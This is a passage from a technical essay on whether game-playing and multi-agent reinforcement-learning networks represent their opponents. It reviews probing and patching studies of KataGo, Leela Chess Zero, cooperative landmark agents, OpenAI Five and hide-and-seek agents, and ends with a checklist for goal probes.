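Most of the evidence suggests that KataGo lost because it misjudged the position, rather than because it had no model of its opponent. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

The error also appears when no adversary is playing. In a discussion of the post *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reports that editing a position to break the ring removes the error, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. He also ran the engines Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on test positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, he says he ran some of his tests a couple of years earlier, before anyone had trained an adversary to aim for these positions.

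Wu's explanation is that the network learned a faulty way of counting liberties, in which each layer passes a running count from stone to neighbouring stone. This works for a group with loose ends, but on a ring the count can keep going round, so that four liberties might register as eight or twelve. He was over 70% confident in the general idea. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one natural game in a thousand, so training would do little to correct the method.

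The vision transformer's defeats are evidence against the part of this explanation that depends on convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, since an agent that plays only its equal may explore too little. But the Go networks that Ju and colleagues tested learned from a million human games, and the 70.44% figure came from their purely convolutional network. The weakness therefore seems to require neither convolution nor self-play. The best common explanation is probably that rings are rare in both human games and self-play, so the networks see too few examples. Self-play adds to the problem because both players share the misjudgement and neither punishes it.

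The "gift" attack fits the same account. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, stops it from recapturing. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The network's predictions for these positions don't change when he switches to a different version of the rule, so it is failing to take a rule of the game into account.

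An opponent model might still have helped. If KataGo's search had used the adversary's real move probabilities, it would have followed the capturing line more often and might have found the danger sooner. An agent that tracked its opponent's style could also have detected that the adversary played worse than an amateur across most of the board while steadily surrounding a single group. Tseng and colleagues list defences that update the victim during play as an option for future work. Although an opponent model might have prevented the losses, its absence didn't necessarily cause them.

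A clearer sign of a missing opponent model would be an agent that judges a position correctly for play between equals but still chooses the wrong move against a particular player. In the small example, an agent does this if it takes the draw against someone who would miss the winning reply 70% of the time. Missed chances against weak players are therefore better evidence of whether a self-play engine models its opponents than surprising defeats are.

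KataGo's network has an extra output that learns to predict the opponent's next move. Wang and colleagues explain that this output speeds up training but plays no part in choosing moves. Since KataGo trains against itself, the output predicts what KataGo would do. A probe should be able to read the opponent's next move from KataGo's activations, because the network was trained to predict it.

### What other kinds of training reward

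In chess and Go, a copy of the agent has the same information and the same goal of winning. The agent gains from predicting the copy's best replies, but it gains nothing from representing the copy's beliefs or goals separately. Researchers have looked for such predicted replies inside a chess network.

Hidden cards change this, because in poker the copy's bets are evidence about its hand. If strong and weak hands are equally common, and the copy raises with 90% of its strong hands and 30% of its weak ones, a raise means a strong hand 75% of the time. The agent can learn these rates from its own play, so it has reason to estimate the copy's cards without representing that another player might bet differently. The same is true in cooperative games such as Hanabi, where a partner's hint can acquire a meaning that only copies of the agent share.

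Wang and colleagues mention two alternatives to ordinary self-play that may produce agents that are harder to exploit, and the two methods would reward different representations. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method behind poker agents that have beaten professionals, aims for equilibrium play, which needs no information about the opponent's type. When an agent instead trains with a population of different agents, recognising the opponent's type can help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such population method, MAESTRO, which selects the training environment and the other player together so that the agent meets varied combinations of the two.

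A network trained on human records has a different task, which is to predict what people did. Information that a player is a beginner improves those predictions, including predictions of mistakes. How much it helps depends on the range of skill in the records. Ju and colleagues used only games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan, near the top of the amateur scale, so skill varies much less in their data than in a collection that includes beginners.

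| Training regime | What the agent gains by representing | What it has little reason to represent |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric self-play with open information, as in chess and Go | The strongest replies and threats available to a copy of itself | The opponent's beliefs, goals or skill as separate variables |
| Hidden-information self-play, as in poker | The cards a copy may hold, given its actions, and what its own actions reveal to that copy | Betting habits that differ from its own |
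| Cooperative self-play, as in Hanabi | What the partner can see, and what its actions mean under the convention that the copies share | Conventions from other training runs |
| Mixed populations | The other agent's type, when earlier behaviour reveals it and it changes the best action | Differences between agents that never affect the best action |
| Human records | The skill, style and likely mistakes of the player whose move comes next | Strong moves that people in the records rarely find |

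## Looking for the opponent's predicted replies in a chess network

AlphaZero's search supplies the opponent's replies, but its network may also have learned to predict them in the single pass that turns a position into move probabilities. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an engine similar in design to AlphaZero. They studied only the policy network, with search turned off, so any future moves they found had to come from training. Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of searches by an earlier version. Even without search, the network plays far better than most amateurs.

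The network is a 15-layer transformer. It keeps a separate list of 768 activations for each of the 64 squares, and components called attention heads carry information between squares. The last step scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on (its target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also stores future moves on the squares those moves involve.

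In one example, White can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the knight move is first, Black's capture second and the rook move third. The rook move is mate only after Black's capture, since otherwise White would play it at once. A network that picks the knight move because it leads to mate therefore has to take account of the rook move, and perhaps of the capture too.

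### Choosing the positions

A network can play well in many positions by rules of thumb, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight. To find positions where such rules fail, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess. Each has a single winning first move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They then used a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters to Leela's 109 million, as a filter. They kept a puzzle if its line had at least three moves and it met three conditions:

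- The weak network gave no more than 10% to any of the player's own moves in the line.
- Leela gave at least 50% to each of those moves.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The condition on the reply keeps the line forced, since nobody could predict the follow-up if the reply were in doubt. It also limits what we can learn about the opponent from the puzzles, because even a very weak network finds the reply in every one.

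Activation patching also needs a second, slightly different board for each puzzle. The researchers generated a few hundred candidates per position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving some other piece. They looked for changes that cut Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while hardly affecting the weak network. If several qualified, they took the one that altered the weak network's move probabilities least. A change that strongly affects Leela but barely affects the weak network probably matters because of something that happens later in the line.

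### Patching one square at a time

The researchers copied the activations for one square at one layer from the run on the altered board into the run on the original board. They then measured how far the log odds of the winning move, ln(p / (1 − p)), fell. For example, a fall of 1.88 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%.

In the early layers, the altered square necessarily had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the last layers, the largest effect came from the first move's target square, from which the network produces its answer. In between, the follow-up's target square became important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88. When Jenner and colleagues instead patched the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle, the average fall was 0.55, enough to take a 50% move to 37%. In the example, the network's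 preference for the knight move therefore depends heavily on what it has stored at h4, where no piece will arrive until two moves later.

The information at h4 still has to reach g6 before it can affect the score of the knight move. When the researchers patched each attention head in turn, the twelfth head in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. A head assigns a weight to every ordered pair of squares, 4,096 in all, and the weight controls how much information passes between them. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight was the one from the follow-up's target to the first move's target. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

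The researchers also found 78 heads whose weights follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. In puzzles with lines of more than three moves, they stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the follow-up's target square. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. The network apparently uses these heads to compute which moves a piece could make from a square it hasn't reached yet.

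### Reading off the follow-up

L12H12 works by matching pairs of squares, so Jenner and colleagues gave their probe the same structure:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y(h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c).

Here t₁ is the target square of the first move, t₃ is the target square of the follow-up and h_y is the list of activations on square y. The probe learns the constant c and the matrices U and V, which shrink each list from 768 numbers to 32. The formula scores each of the 64 squares by how well its activations match those on the first move's target. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if one square scored 6 and all the others scored 0, that square would have a probability of about 86%.

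On puzzles it had not seen in training, the probe identified the follow-up's target square with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The same probe trained on an untrained copy of Leela reached 15%. The filter had kept only puzzles where the weak network gave the follow-up a probability of no more than 10%, even with the first two moves already on the board, so the probe was not just picking out an obvious move.

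### The opponent's reply

These results all concern moves by the player whose turn it is. When Jenner and colleagues looked at the target square of the opponent's reply, they found no comparable effect.

Most of their puzzles can't show such an effect clearly, because in 83% of them the first move and the reply have the same target square, as when Black's pawn takes the knight on g6. The share was 47% before filtering, which favours puzzles that start with a sacrifice, probably because a weak network seldom gives up a piece. Patching the shared square disturbs any information stored there about the reply, but it also disturbs the score of the first move, and no measurement on that square can separate the two effects.

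In the other 17% of puzzles, roughly 3,800, the reply lands on a different square from the first move. The reply's target is then one of the "other squares", whose largest effect was well below that of the first move's target. Cutting L12H12's link from the follow-up's square to the reply's square also had less effect than cutting its link to the first move's square. However, most effects were weaker in this group, including those for the player's own follow-up. In L12H12 the pattern reversed, and zeroing the other 4,095 weights did more damage than zeroing the link to the first move's square. Some of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

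In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied the same network and sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In his notation, 112 means that the first two moves land on one square and the third on another.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the follow-up's square |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece that just moved, and the player follows up elsewhere | Strong |
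| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the player captures the piece that just moved | Weak |

Cruz found no pattern in which a separate square for either of the opponent's moves (the second and fourth) had a significant direct effect. In the 122 puzzles, the reply and the follow-up share a square, so a patch would damage both if the network stored both there. These puzzles show the weakest effect of the three patterns, which suggests that the network may not store both there. The comparison is loose, though, because the patterns also differ in other ways, such as how often they involve a sacrifice.

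Cruz's probes, by contrast, predicted the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy in puzzles whose five moves land on five different squares. The result for the second move, the opponent's first reply, is hard to interpret because probes on an untrained network also did notably better on the first two moves than on later ones. The fourth move, the opponent's second reply, is better evidence that the network encodes something about the opponent. The probes predicted it less accurately than the fifth move, although a network that worked through the line one move at a time would have to compute the fourth move first. Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly, or with more uncertainty, than its own.

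### How far ahead, and along how many lines

Cruz traced the player's own moves further ahead than Jenner and colleagues had. In longer puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth move affected the choice of first move in most patterns. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect, and probes for that move did only slightly better than on an untrained network, so it is probably near the limit of the network's lookahead. L12H12 also carried information back from these later squares. It responded to the same arrangements of squares whether they occurred at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, which suggests a general mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

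He also tested whether the network considers more than one line. He selected about 600 positions in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as one would expect if the network compares the two lines and the patch disrupts one of them.

The two plans, though, branch at the player's own turn. To keep the analysis manageable, Cruz required the network to be at least 70% confident of the opponent's reply within each line, so the experiment shows two plans with one expected reply each. A search also compares different replies to the same move, and these positions can't show whether the network does this.

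### Why patching might miss the reply

Jenner and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the missing effect. One is that the replies in their puzzles are obvious. A network might work out an obvious recapture in several places, so patching one place would change little, as with the backup units in the toy guard network. It might also have learned "sacrifice, then mate" as a single pattern with no separate part for the reply.

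The choice of altered boards adds to this problem. An extra pawn might block the rook's check but leave Black's best reply unchanged. The activations representing this reply might then be the same in both runs, so copying them would have no effect. Such cases are probably common, because the researchers chose alterations that barely affect the weak network, and the replies are moves that the weak network can find.

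Their other explanation is that removing the opponent's best reply from the network's calculation doesn't make the first move look worse. If a patch removed Black's capture from that calculation, the knight move might look even better, since White would appear to keep the knight. The experiment wouldn't detect this because it measures how much a patch lowers the odds of the winning move.

Cruz raises a third possibility, that the network uses the reply indirectly. The rook move works only because Black has captured, so the network may store the capture as part of its representation of the rook move. The success of the probes would be consistent with this, but it would also be consistent with a network that computes the reply and never uses it, like the guard network that copied the hat's colour.

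The first two explanations are enough to account for the missing effect, so its absence is only weak evidence that the network ignores replies, and no evidence that it uses them. Puzzles with an obvious reply to a winning move are a poor test, because an opponent's reply matters most when it refutes a move. The previous section's example of a move that loses to one reply and wins against all others would make a better test.

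A researcher could collect positions in which a tempting capture fails because of a single strong reply, such as a bishop move to an otherwise unimportant square, and then make an altered copy of each position without the replying piece. If the network stores the refutation on the reply's target square and uses it, copying that square's activations from the altered board into the original should raise the network's odds of making the bad capture. As a control, the researcher could patch the target square of a harmless reply. Existing experiments instead measure a fall in the odds of a good move.

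### Correct look-ahead, wrong move

Even if the network predicts a reply and uses the prediction, it may not act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, revised 2026), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They adapted the logit lens, which feeds the activations at an intermediate layer straight to the output stage. This shows which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

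In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but no longer did by the end of the network. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648, compared with 23,601 that the network solves. The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and the network usually plays a quiet move instead. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate.

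The look-ahead mechanism was working normally in these positions. Patching the follow-up's square produced the same pattern as in solved puzzles, though with somewhat smaller effects. Probes found the follow-up with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues also examined forgotten puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end and patching had shown look-ahead. Cutting the single link in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when all of L12H12's other links were cut. A second head partly backs up L12H12, and cutting the link in both heads raised the figure to 44.4%.

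Their explanation is that the last layers favour safe play, a habit that serves the network well in ordinary games and misleads it when the right move is a sacrifice. To test this, they measured how much the network's preferred moves change certain features of the position, using the scoring terms of an older version of the Stockfish engine. For a feature c,

Δc = Σ π(m) · (c(s′) − c(s)), summed over the legal moves m,

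where π(m) is the probability that the network gives to move m, s is the current position and s′ is the position after the move. They then calculated which direction of change in the activations would raise or lower this quantity, and pushed the activations along it. This kind of intervention is called steering.

The best result came from weakening the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. Doing this at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Pushing in random directions did not have this effect.

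The steering result supports the idea that caution overrides the correct move, but part of the gain may come from a general push towards aggression, which would raise the score by itself because puzzles reward aggressive moves more often than ordinary positions do. In the general set, the steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that it had not solved at any layer without steering, so steering did more than restore answers the network had already found. The experiments with L12H12 are better evidence that look-ahead contributed to the forgotten answers.

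The ladder's second claim, that a network uses a piece of information, therefore means only that the information influences the network's choice of move. In the forgotten puzzles, the follow-up raises the probability of the winning move, but other influences outweigh it. The same could happen with information about an opponent. A self-play engine that takes a draw against a weak player may be unable to represent the player's weakness, or may represent it and still choose the draw. Missed chances are evidence against an opponent model only when the researcher has also looked inside the network.

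### Threats by the other side

In the steering experiment, "opponent threats" is a score from a formula that Stockfish's programmers wrote. It adds up features of the board, such as undefended pieces and pawns that can safely advance to attack something more valuable. Sandmann and colleagues found that changing how much the network's moves reduce this score changes which puzzles it solves. They didn't identify a variable inside the network that represents the threats, so the experiment doesn't show that Leela represents what its opponent is threatening.

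McGrath and colleagues had used the same Stockfish terms as targets for their probes of AlphaZero, with separate scores for each side's threats, mobility and king safety. They found that many such concepts are easier to predict from the network's layers than from the board, which is evidence that training makes facts about the opponent's position more accessible. They also tracked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's valuation of positions. Early in training, the valuation depended mainly on material (the count of pieces), and king safety and mobility became important only later. King safety depends partly on how many enemy pieces attack the squares around the king, so the trained network's valuation reflects what the opponent's pieces can reach. But this does not show that the network predicts the opponent's reply, because a queen that attacks a rook threatens it whether or not the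 opponent intends to take it.

Go players have names for situations that depend directly on the opponent's replies, such as the ladder, in which one player repeatedly threatens capture and the other can't escape by extending the threatened group. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) describes an attempt to find such concepts in Go networks using linear probes, with labels drawn from written commentary on 10,000 games. A probe that detected ladders would be more interesting than one that detected attacked pieces, because recognising a ladder normally requires following a sequence of forced replies.

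The researcher would first have to check what the network receives as input. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), which describes KataGo, says that the network's inputs include the stones that a ladder can capture and the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. An ordinary program works these out before the network runs. Reading ladders from KataGo's activations would therefore recover information the network was given, like reading the hat's colour in the toy network.

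### Which claims the chess evidence supports

Leela's representation of its own follow-up meets the standard for the second claim on the ladder, since probes can read it and patching it changes the network's choice in the expected direction. The evidence on the opponent's reply supports only the first claim, and it rests mainly on the fourth move, because the second move is comparatively easy to decode even from an untrained network. Describing the whole result as look-ahead can hide this difference. A network might represent "knight to g6, then rook to h4" as its own plan and treat Black's capture as part of the board's mechanics, like the rule that a rook moves in straight lines.

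Better experiments might support the second claim about the reply, but ordinary chess can't test the third, that the network has a separate variable for the particular opponent, because both players see the same board. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes AlphaZero's training as assuming optimal play, so AlphaZero had no use for such a variable. Jenner and colleagues retrained Leela to ignore earlier positions, so the version that they and Cruz used could not have adapted to an opponent. It would predict the same reply from a beginner as from a grandmaster.

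## Decoding other agents' goals from an agent's hidden state

Agents in a shared world can head for different places at the same time, and each can do better by working out where the others are going, whereas a chess network doesn't need to represent its opponent's goal because every opponent wants to win. A researcher can train a probe to predict another agent's destination from one agent's activations, then compare the prediction with where that other agent ends up.

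### Three agents and three landmarks

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, used a game with three agents and three landmarks on a flat field. They later extended the work in a journal version with the same title (2022). The agents start in random positions and have 25 timesteps to cover all three landmarks, which normally requires each agent to go to a different one. They can't send messages, and nobody tells them who should go where. The reward at each step is

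r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c,

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts the collisions. If the nearest agents are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 away from the three landmarks and there is one collision, the reward is −1.8. (The 2018 paper prints the formula without its first minus sign, which must be a slip, because agents would then gain by staying away from the landmarks.)

Each agent receives 14 numbers, which give its own velocity and position and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other two agents. They don't include the other agents' velocities, and the network has no memory, so the agent can't tell which way the others are moving and has to estimate their destinations from a single snapshot.

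The training method, multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), gives each agent two networks. The actor, μ, turns the agent's own observation into an action. The critic, Q, estimates future reward from the observations and actions of all three agents. Training adjusts the actor's weights θ along

∇θᵢ J = E[∇θᵢ μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∇aᵢ Qᵢ(x, a₁, a₂, a₃)], with aᵢ = μᵢ(oᵢ),

where oᵢ is agent i's observation, x is everyone's observations and aᵢ is agent i's action. Suppose the critic's estimate rises when agent 1 accelerates a little more to the left, given what the other two are doing. Training then makes agent 1 accelerate further left in similar positions. After training, the agents play without their critics. The critic's access to the other agents' actions can therefore shape what an actor learns, but it can't supply those actions during play.

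After 100,000 training episodes, Matiisen and colleagues froze the networks and recorded 4,000 more episodes. For each timestep, they trained a separate linear probe to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end of the episode. In the journal version, probes on the actor's first hidden layer predicted the other agents' landmarks with 55% to 80% accuracy, improving as the episode went on. The 2018 version reports 50% to 70%. Chance accuracy was 33%, and probes on the raw observation and on the chosen action scored close to that.

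Accuracy was lower in the second hidden layer than in the first. Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the second layer is used mostly to choose the action. They also point out that an agent only needs information about whether its own landmark will be free, not about which partner is going to which other landmark. This might explain why accuracy stayed below 100% even at the end of an episode, when the partners had arrived.

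### Preferred landmarks

These accuracies come from a modified version of the training because the agents in the standard version had developed favourite landmarks, which was a serious confound. The table shows one training run. The middle column covers episodes in which each agent ended on a different landmark, and the last column comes from a test described below.

| Agent | How often it covered landmarks 1, 2 and 3 | Team's success when only landmark 1, 2 or 3 was left for it |
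|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74%, 25%, 1% | 65%, 42%, 3% |
| 2 | 25%, 75%, 0% | 28%, 75%, 2% |
| 3 | 1%, 0%, 99% | 5%, 2%, 78% |

A probe that always predicted landmark 3 for agent 3 would be right in 99% of these episodes without using the activations. The other agents could rely on the same regularity. Agent 1, for example, could learn to avoid landmark 3 because agent 3 almost always goes there, and its weights could encode this without any activation that tracks agent 3's destination.

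The shortcut works because each partner's coordinates always occupy the same place in the observation. Matiisen and colleagues removed it by shuffling the order of the agents at the start of every training episode, so that each place could hold a different partner's coordinates from one episode to the next. Some preference for particular landmarks remained, which may be why the probes on observations and actions scored slightly above chance. Shuffling also changes training and so produces different agents. To study the original agents, a researcher would have to compare the probe with a rule that always names the partner's favourite landmark.

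Shuffling doesn't remove a second shortcut, which is to guess a partner's landmark from the agent's own. The probes decoded an agent's own landmark more accurately than its partners'. If all three agents end on different landmarks, a probe that could decode only the agent's own destination would still identify a partner's correctly half the time, so the fair baseline is closer to 50% than to 33%. The lowest accuracies are no better than that, although 80% is well above it. A researcher could control for this by scoring the probe separately for each landmark the agent itself ends on.

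A simple geometric rule might also explain the probes' accuracy. The probes beat 33% at the first timestep, before any agent had moved, and Matiisen and colleagues suggest that the network may assume each agent will go to the nearest landmark. A linear probe can't calculate distances from coordinates, so the raw observation is an easy baseline to beat. A stronger test would also compare the probes with the nearest-landmark rule itself and with an untrained network, whose 128 random units per layer might make distances easier to decode, but Matiisen and colleagues report neither comparison. Their result shows that the first layer makes partners' likely destinations easier to decode, though this may require little more than computing how close each agent is to each landmark.

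### Partners with fixed goals

Matiisen and colleagues also paired each trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, named after a television character who always insists on the same seat. Each Sheldon agent goes straight to its own fixed landmark, so the pair leaves one landmark free. A trained agent that responds to its partners' behaviour should take the free landmark, whichever one it is.

The agents trained in the standard way often didn't. In the run shown above, agent 3's team succeeded in 78% of episodes when agent 3's favourite landmark was free, but in only 2% when landmark 2 was free. With agent 3's usual partners, the team succeeded in 48%. Averages over five runs show how three changes to the training affected this.

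| Training | Success with usual partners | Success with fixed-goal partners |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MADDPG | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One network shared by all agents | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several networks for each position | 60.8% | 29.5% |

The last method was meant to expose agents to more varied partners, but the agents still came to favour some partners over others. Shuffling gave the best result with fixed-goal partners and almost closed the gap between the two columns.

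This may make the shuffled agents look more adaptable than they are, because the Sheldon agents never fail to do their part. If three agents each independently did their part in 75% of episodes, all three would succeed together in about 42%, close to the 43% that shuffled agents achieved. With two perfect partners, one such agent should succeed in 75% of episodes, but the shuffled agents succeeded in only about 40%. Independence is a crude assumption for agents that have to coordinate, but the comparison suggests that shuffled agents still adapt poorly to unfamiliar partners.

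The fixed-goal tests measured the team's success, not the probe's accuracy. A further experiment could run the probe while a Sheldon agent walks past the nearest landmark on its way to another. If the decoded destination is always the nearest landmark, the network is tracking distance. Editing the decoded destination in the hidden state would then show whether the agent uses it, which Matiisen and colleagues did not test.

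### Capture the flag

Fixed preferences are less of a problem when partners and maps keep changing. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents together on capture the flag, a video game in which each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents played in pairs on randomly generated maps, with teammates and opponents drawn from the group. They learned from the screen image and game points.

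Jaderberg and colleagues trained linear probes on the agent's memory to predict the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, each at five moments from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 50%. The probe for whether both flags were lying away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% for a probe of an agent trained by self-play.

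That question is about objects. Others, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?", are about the agent itself. Even "Did I see my teammate recently?" is about what has appeared on the agent's screen, rather than what the teammate is doing or wants.

Single units in the network carried the clearest information about other players. One was active when the agent's teammate held the flag, and another when an opponent did. Jaderberg and colleagues counted a unit as selective if a simple threshold on its activation classified more than 97% of moments correctly. This standard is less demanding for rare events, because always answering "no" is correct at most moments.

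The agent's screen also displays the status of the flags. Jaderberg and colleagues traced which pixels affected the unit for an opponent holding the flag. In one scene, the unit responded first to the opponent carrying the flag and then, after the agent's team had tagged that opponent, to the on-screen display. The unit therefore tracks a fact about another player, but the display partly supplies that fact. A player who holds the flag probably wants to take it home, but a unit can detect that the player has the flag without representing that goal.

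The questions about the future cover too short a period to show whether the hidden state represents other players' goals. The agent receives 15 observations a second, so 20 frames is at most about 1.3 seconds. A player running towards a doorway will usually be through it by then, and the probe could predict this from position and speed alone.

### OpenAI Five

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, decoded predictions of events much further in the future. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five characters destroy each other's towers on the way to the enemy base. It learned by playing against current and past versions of itself. Each character had its own network with a memory, and Raiman and colleagues trained decoders on that memory to predict when the agent's team would destroy an enemy tower and when the enemy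 would destroy one of the team's buildings.

The decoders' training target was

yₜ = max(γ · yₜ₊₁, xₜ), with γ = 1 − 1/900,

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise. The target rises towards 1 as the event approaches, and is about 0.6 a minute beforehand. Training used slices of only 34 seconds, so for later events the decoder's own prediction at the end of a slice served as the target.

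On 1,000 self-play games, predictions about the agent's own team were best at about version 10,000 of the network, while predictions about the enemy kept improving up to version 56,000, the last one tested. Raiman and colleagues report evidence that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the human world champions, for example, the decoder predicted an attack on the middle towers 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them.

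The plans of the agent's own team are easier to interpret than the enemy's, since the network produces the team's actions. A prediction that the enemy will destroy a tower may only reflect that the tower is damaged and several enemies are nearby. Raiman and colleagues don't report how well the same decoder does on the raw observations. Their decoders were also non-linear, so they could have combined such facts themselves, as the more powerful probe does with the flag and shield colours in the toy guard network. Predictions improved as the agent trained, which is some evidence that its memory came to hold more about the enemy, although stronger versions of the agent may also play more predictable games.

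### Hide-and-seek

Of these games, hide-and-seek should give an agent the most reason to track what another agent knows. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), hiders get +1 if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers get the opposite. An agent sees others only if they are in its line of sight and within a 135-degree cone in front of it. Over hundreds of millions of episodes, hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, then seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and finally hiders learned to lock the ramps away.

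None of Baker and colleagues' transfer tests measured whether an agent could tell what another agent knew or intended, although these strategies look as if they depend on anticipating the other side. In one test, they froze the agent's network and trained a classifier on its memory to count boxes that had disappeared behind a wall. In the others, the agent had to return to its starting point after locking a box, lock four boxes in an order it had to discover, place boxes on marked sites or build a shelter around a cylinder. Hide-and-seek training gave a slight advantage in the two locking tasks and in placing boxes.

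No published study appears to probe these hiders for representations of what seekers know or intend. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to the game with pretrained agents and compares their strategies with those of the 2019 agents. Pretraining makes such agents less useful for studying what agents can learn from play alone.

The closest experiment is *Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019), in which a hider learns from camera images to escape a scripted seeker. Chen and colleagues probed seven versions of the hider for whether the seeker could see it. Probe accuracy ranged from 63% to 95%, compared with 60% to 71% for untrained networks. It reached 95% both for a hider given an extra reward for staying out of sight and for one without that reward that faced a less predictable seeker.

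This is good evidence that training made the hider's visibility easier to decode. But the scripted seeker runs towards the hider whenever the hider is in view, so a probe might do well by detecting a seeker that is close and facing the camera. Whether the seeker can see the hider now is also different from what it knows about the hider. When this seeker loses sight of the hider, it goes to where it last saw it. A hider that tracked the seeker's knowledge would need to represent that location after moving elsewhere.

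Baker and colleagues' hiders have memory that could store where a seeker last saw an object, and the simulator already calculates what each agent can see. A researcher could record where a seeker last saw each ramp, then set up episodes in which a hider moves a ramp while the seeker is looking away. The probe would have to decode the position where the seeker last saw the ramp from the hider's memory, and only episodes in which that position differs from the ramp's true position would count. To test for intentions, the researcher could script seekers that start from the same place, with some going for a ramp and others for a box.

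The choice of hider also matters, because the most advanced hiders try to lock every ramp and box before the seekers can move, which protects them whatever the seekers know. Hiders from earlier in training may benefit more from tracking what a seeker knows, so a negative result from the most advanced hiders alone would not be conclusive.

### Newer probes

Recent work on driving includes two of the missing steps, a raw-input baseline and an intervention. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) probed one policy trained by reinforcement learning and two trained on recorded human driving. The probe predicted which cell of an 8-by-8 grid another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Predictions from the networks' layers were more accurate than those from the raw input, mostly for simple behaviour such as driving straight. But in near-collisions,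 the policies often failed to predict the critical vehicle's movement in time.

Jeon and colleagues then edited the activations to correct wrong predictions, and the car's own plan shifted towards a safer path. This suggests that the policies use their predictions of other vehicles. However, the researchers also used a probe to read the plan, so measuring the change in steering and braking would be a stronger test. Decoding a vehicle's position four seconds ahead also shows only that the network predicts behaviour, not whether it represents where the driver wants to go.

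Two other recent papers decode goals under conditions that make the result less surprising. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network trained to predict recorded goal-directed behaviour in a gridworld. Linear probes could read the current subgoal from its deeper layers, although the records never stated it, but information about the subgoal was directly useful for predicting the behaviour. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a network trained on labels for a partner's intentions, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. Decoding intentions from that network shows that the labelled training worked, but it doesn't show that agents learn to represent intentions through play.

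### A checklist for goal probes

1. **Decode from the raw observation.** Train the same probe on the agent's input, covering as many past steps as its memory does. Include an untrained network and simple rules such as "the nearest landmark" or "this partner's favourite". The agent's own destination should be a baseline too, because it can rule out some of its partners' options.
2. **Hold out partners.** Train the probe on episodes with some partners and test it with others whose goals the researcher has set. If accuracy falls to the baseline, the probe had probably learned the habits of particular partners. Networks that learn a code for each type of opponent need this check as well.
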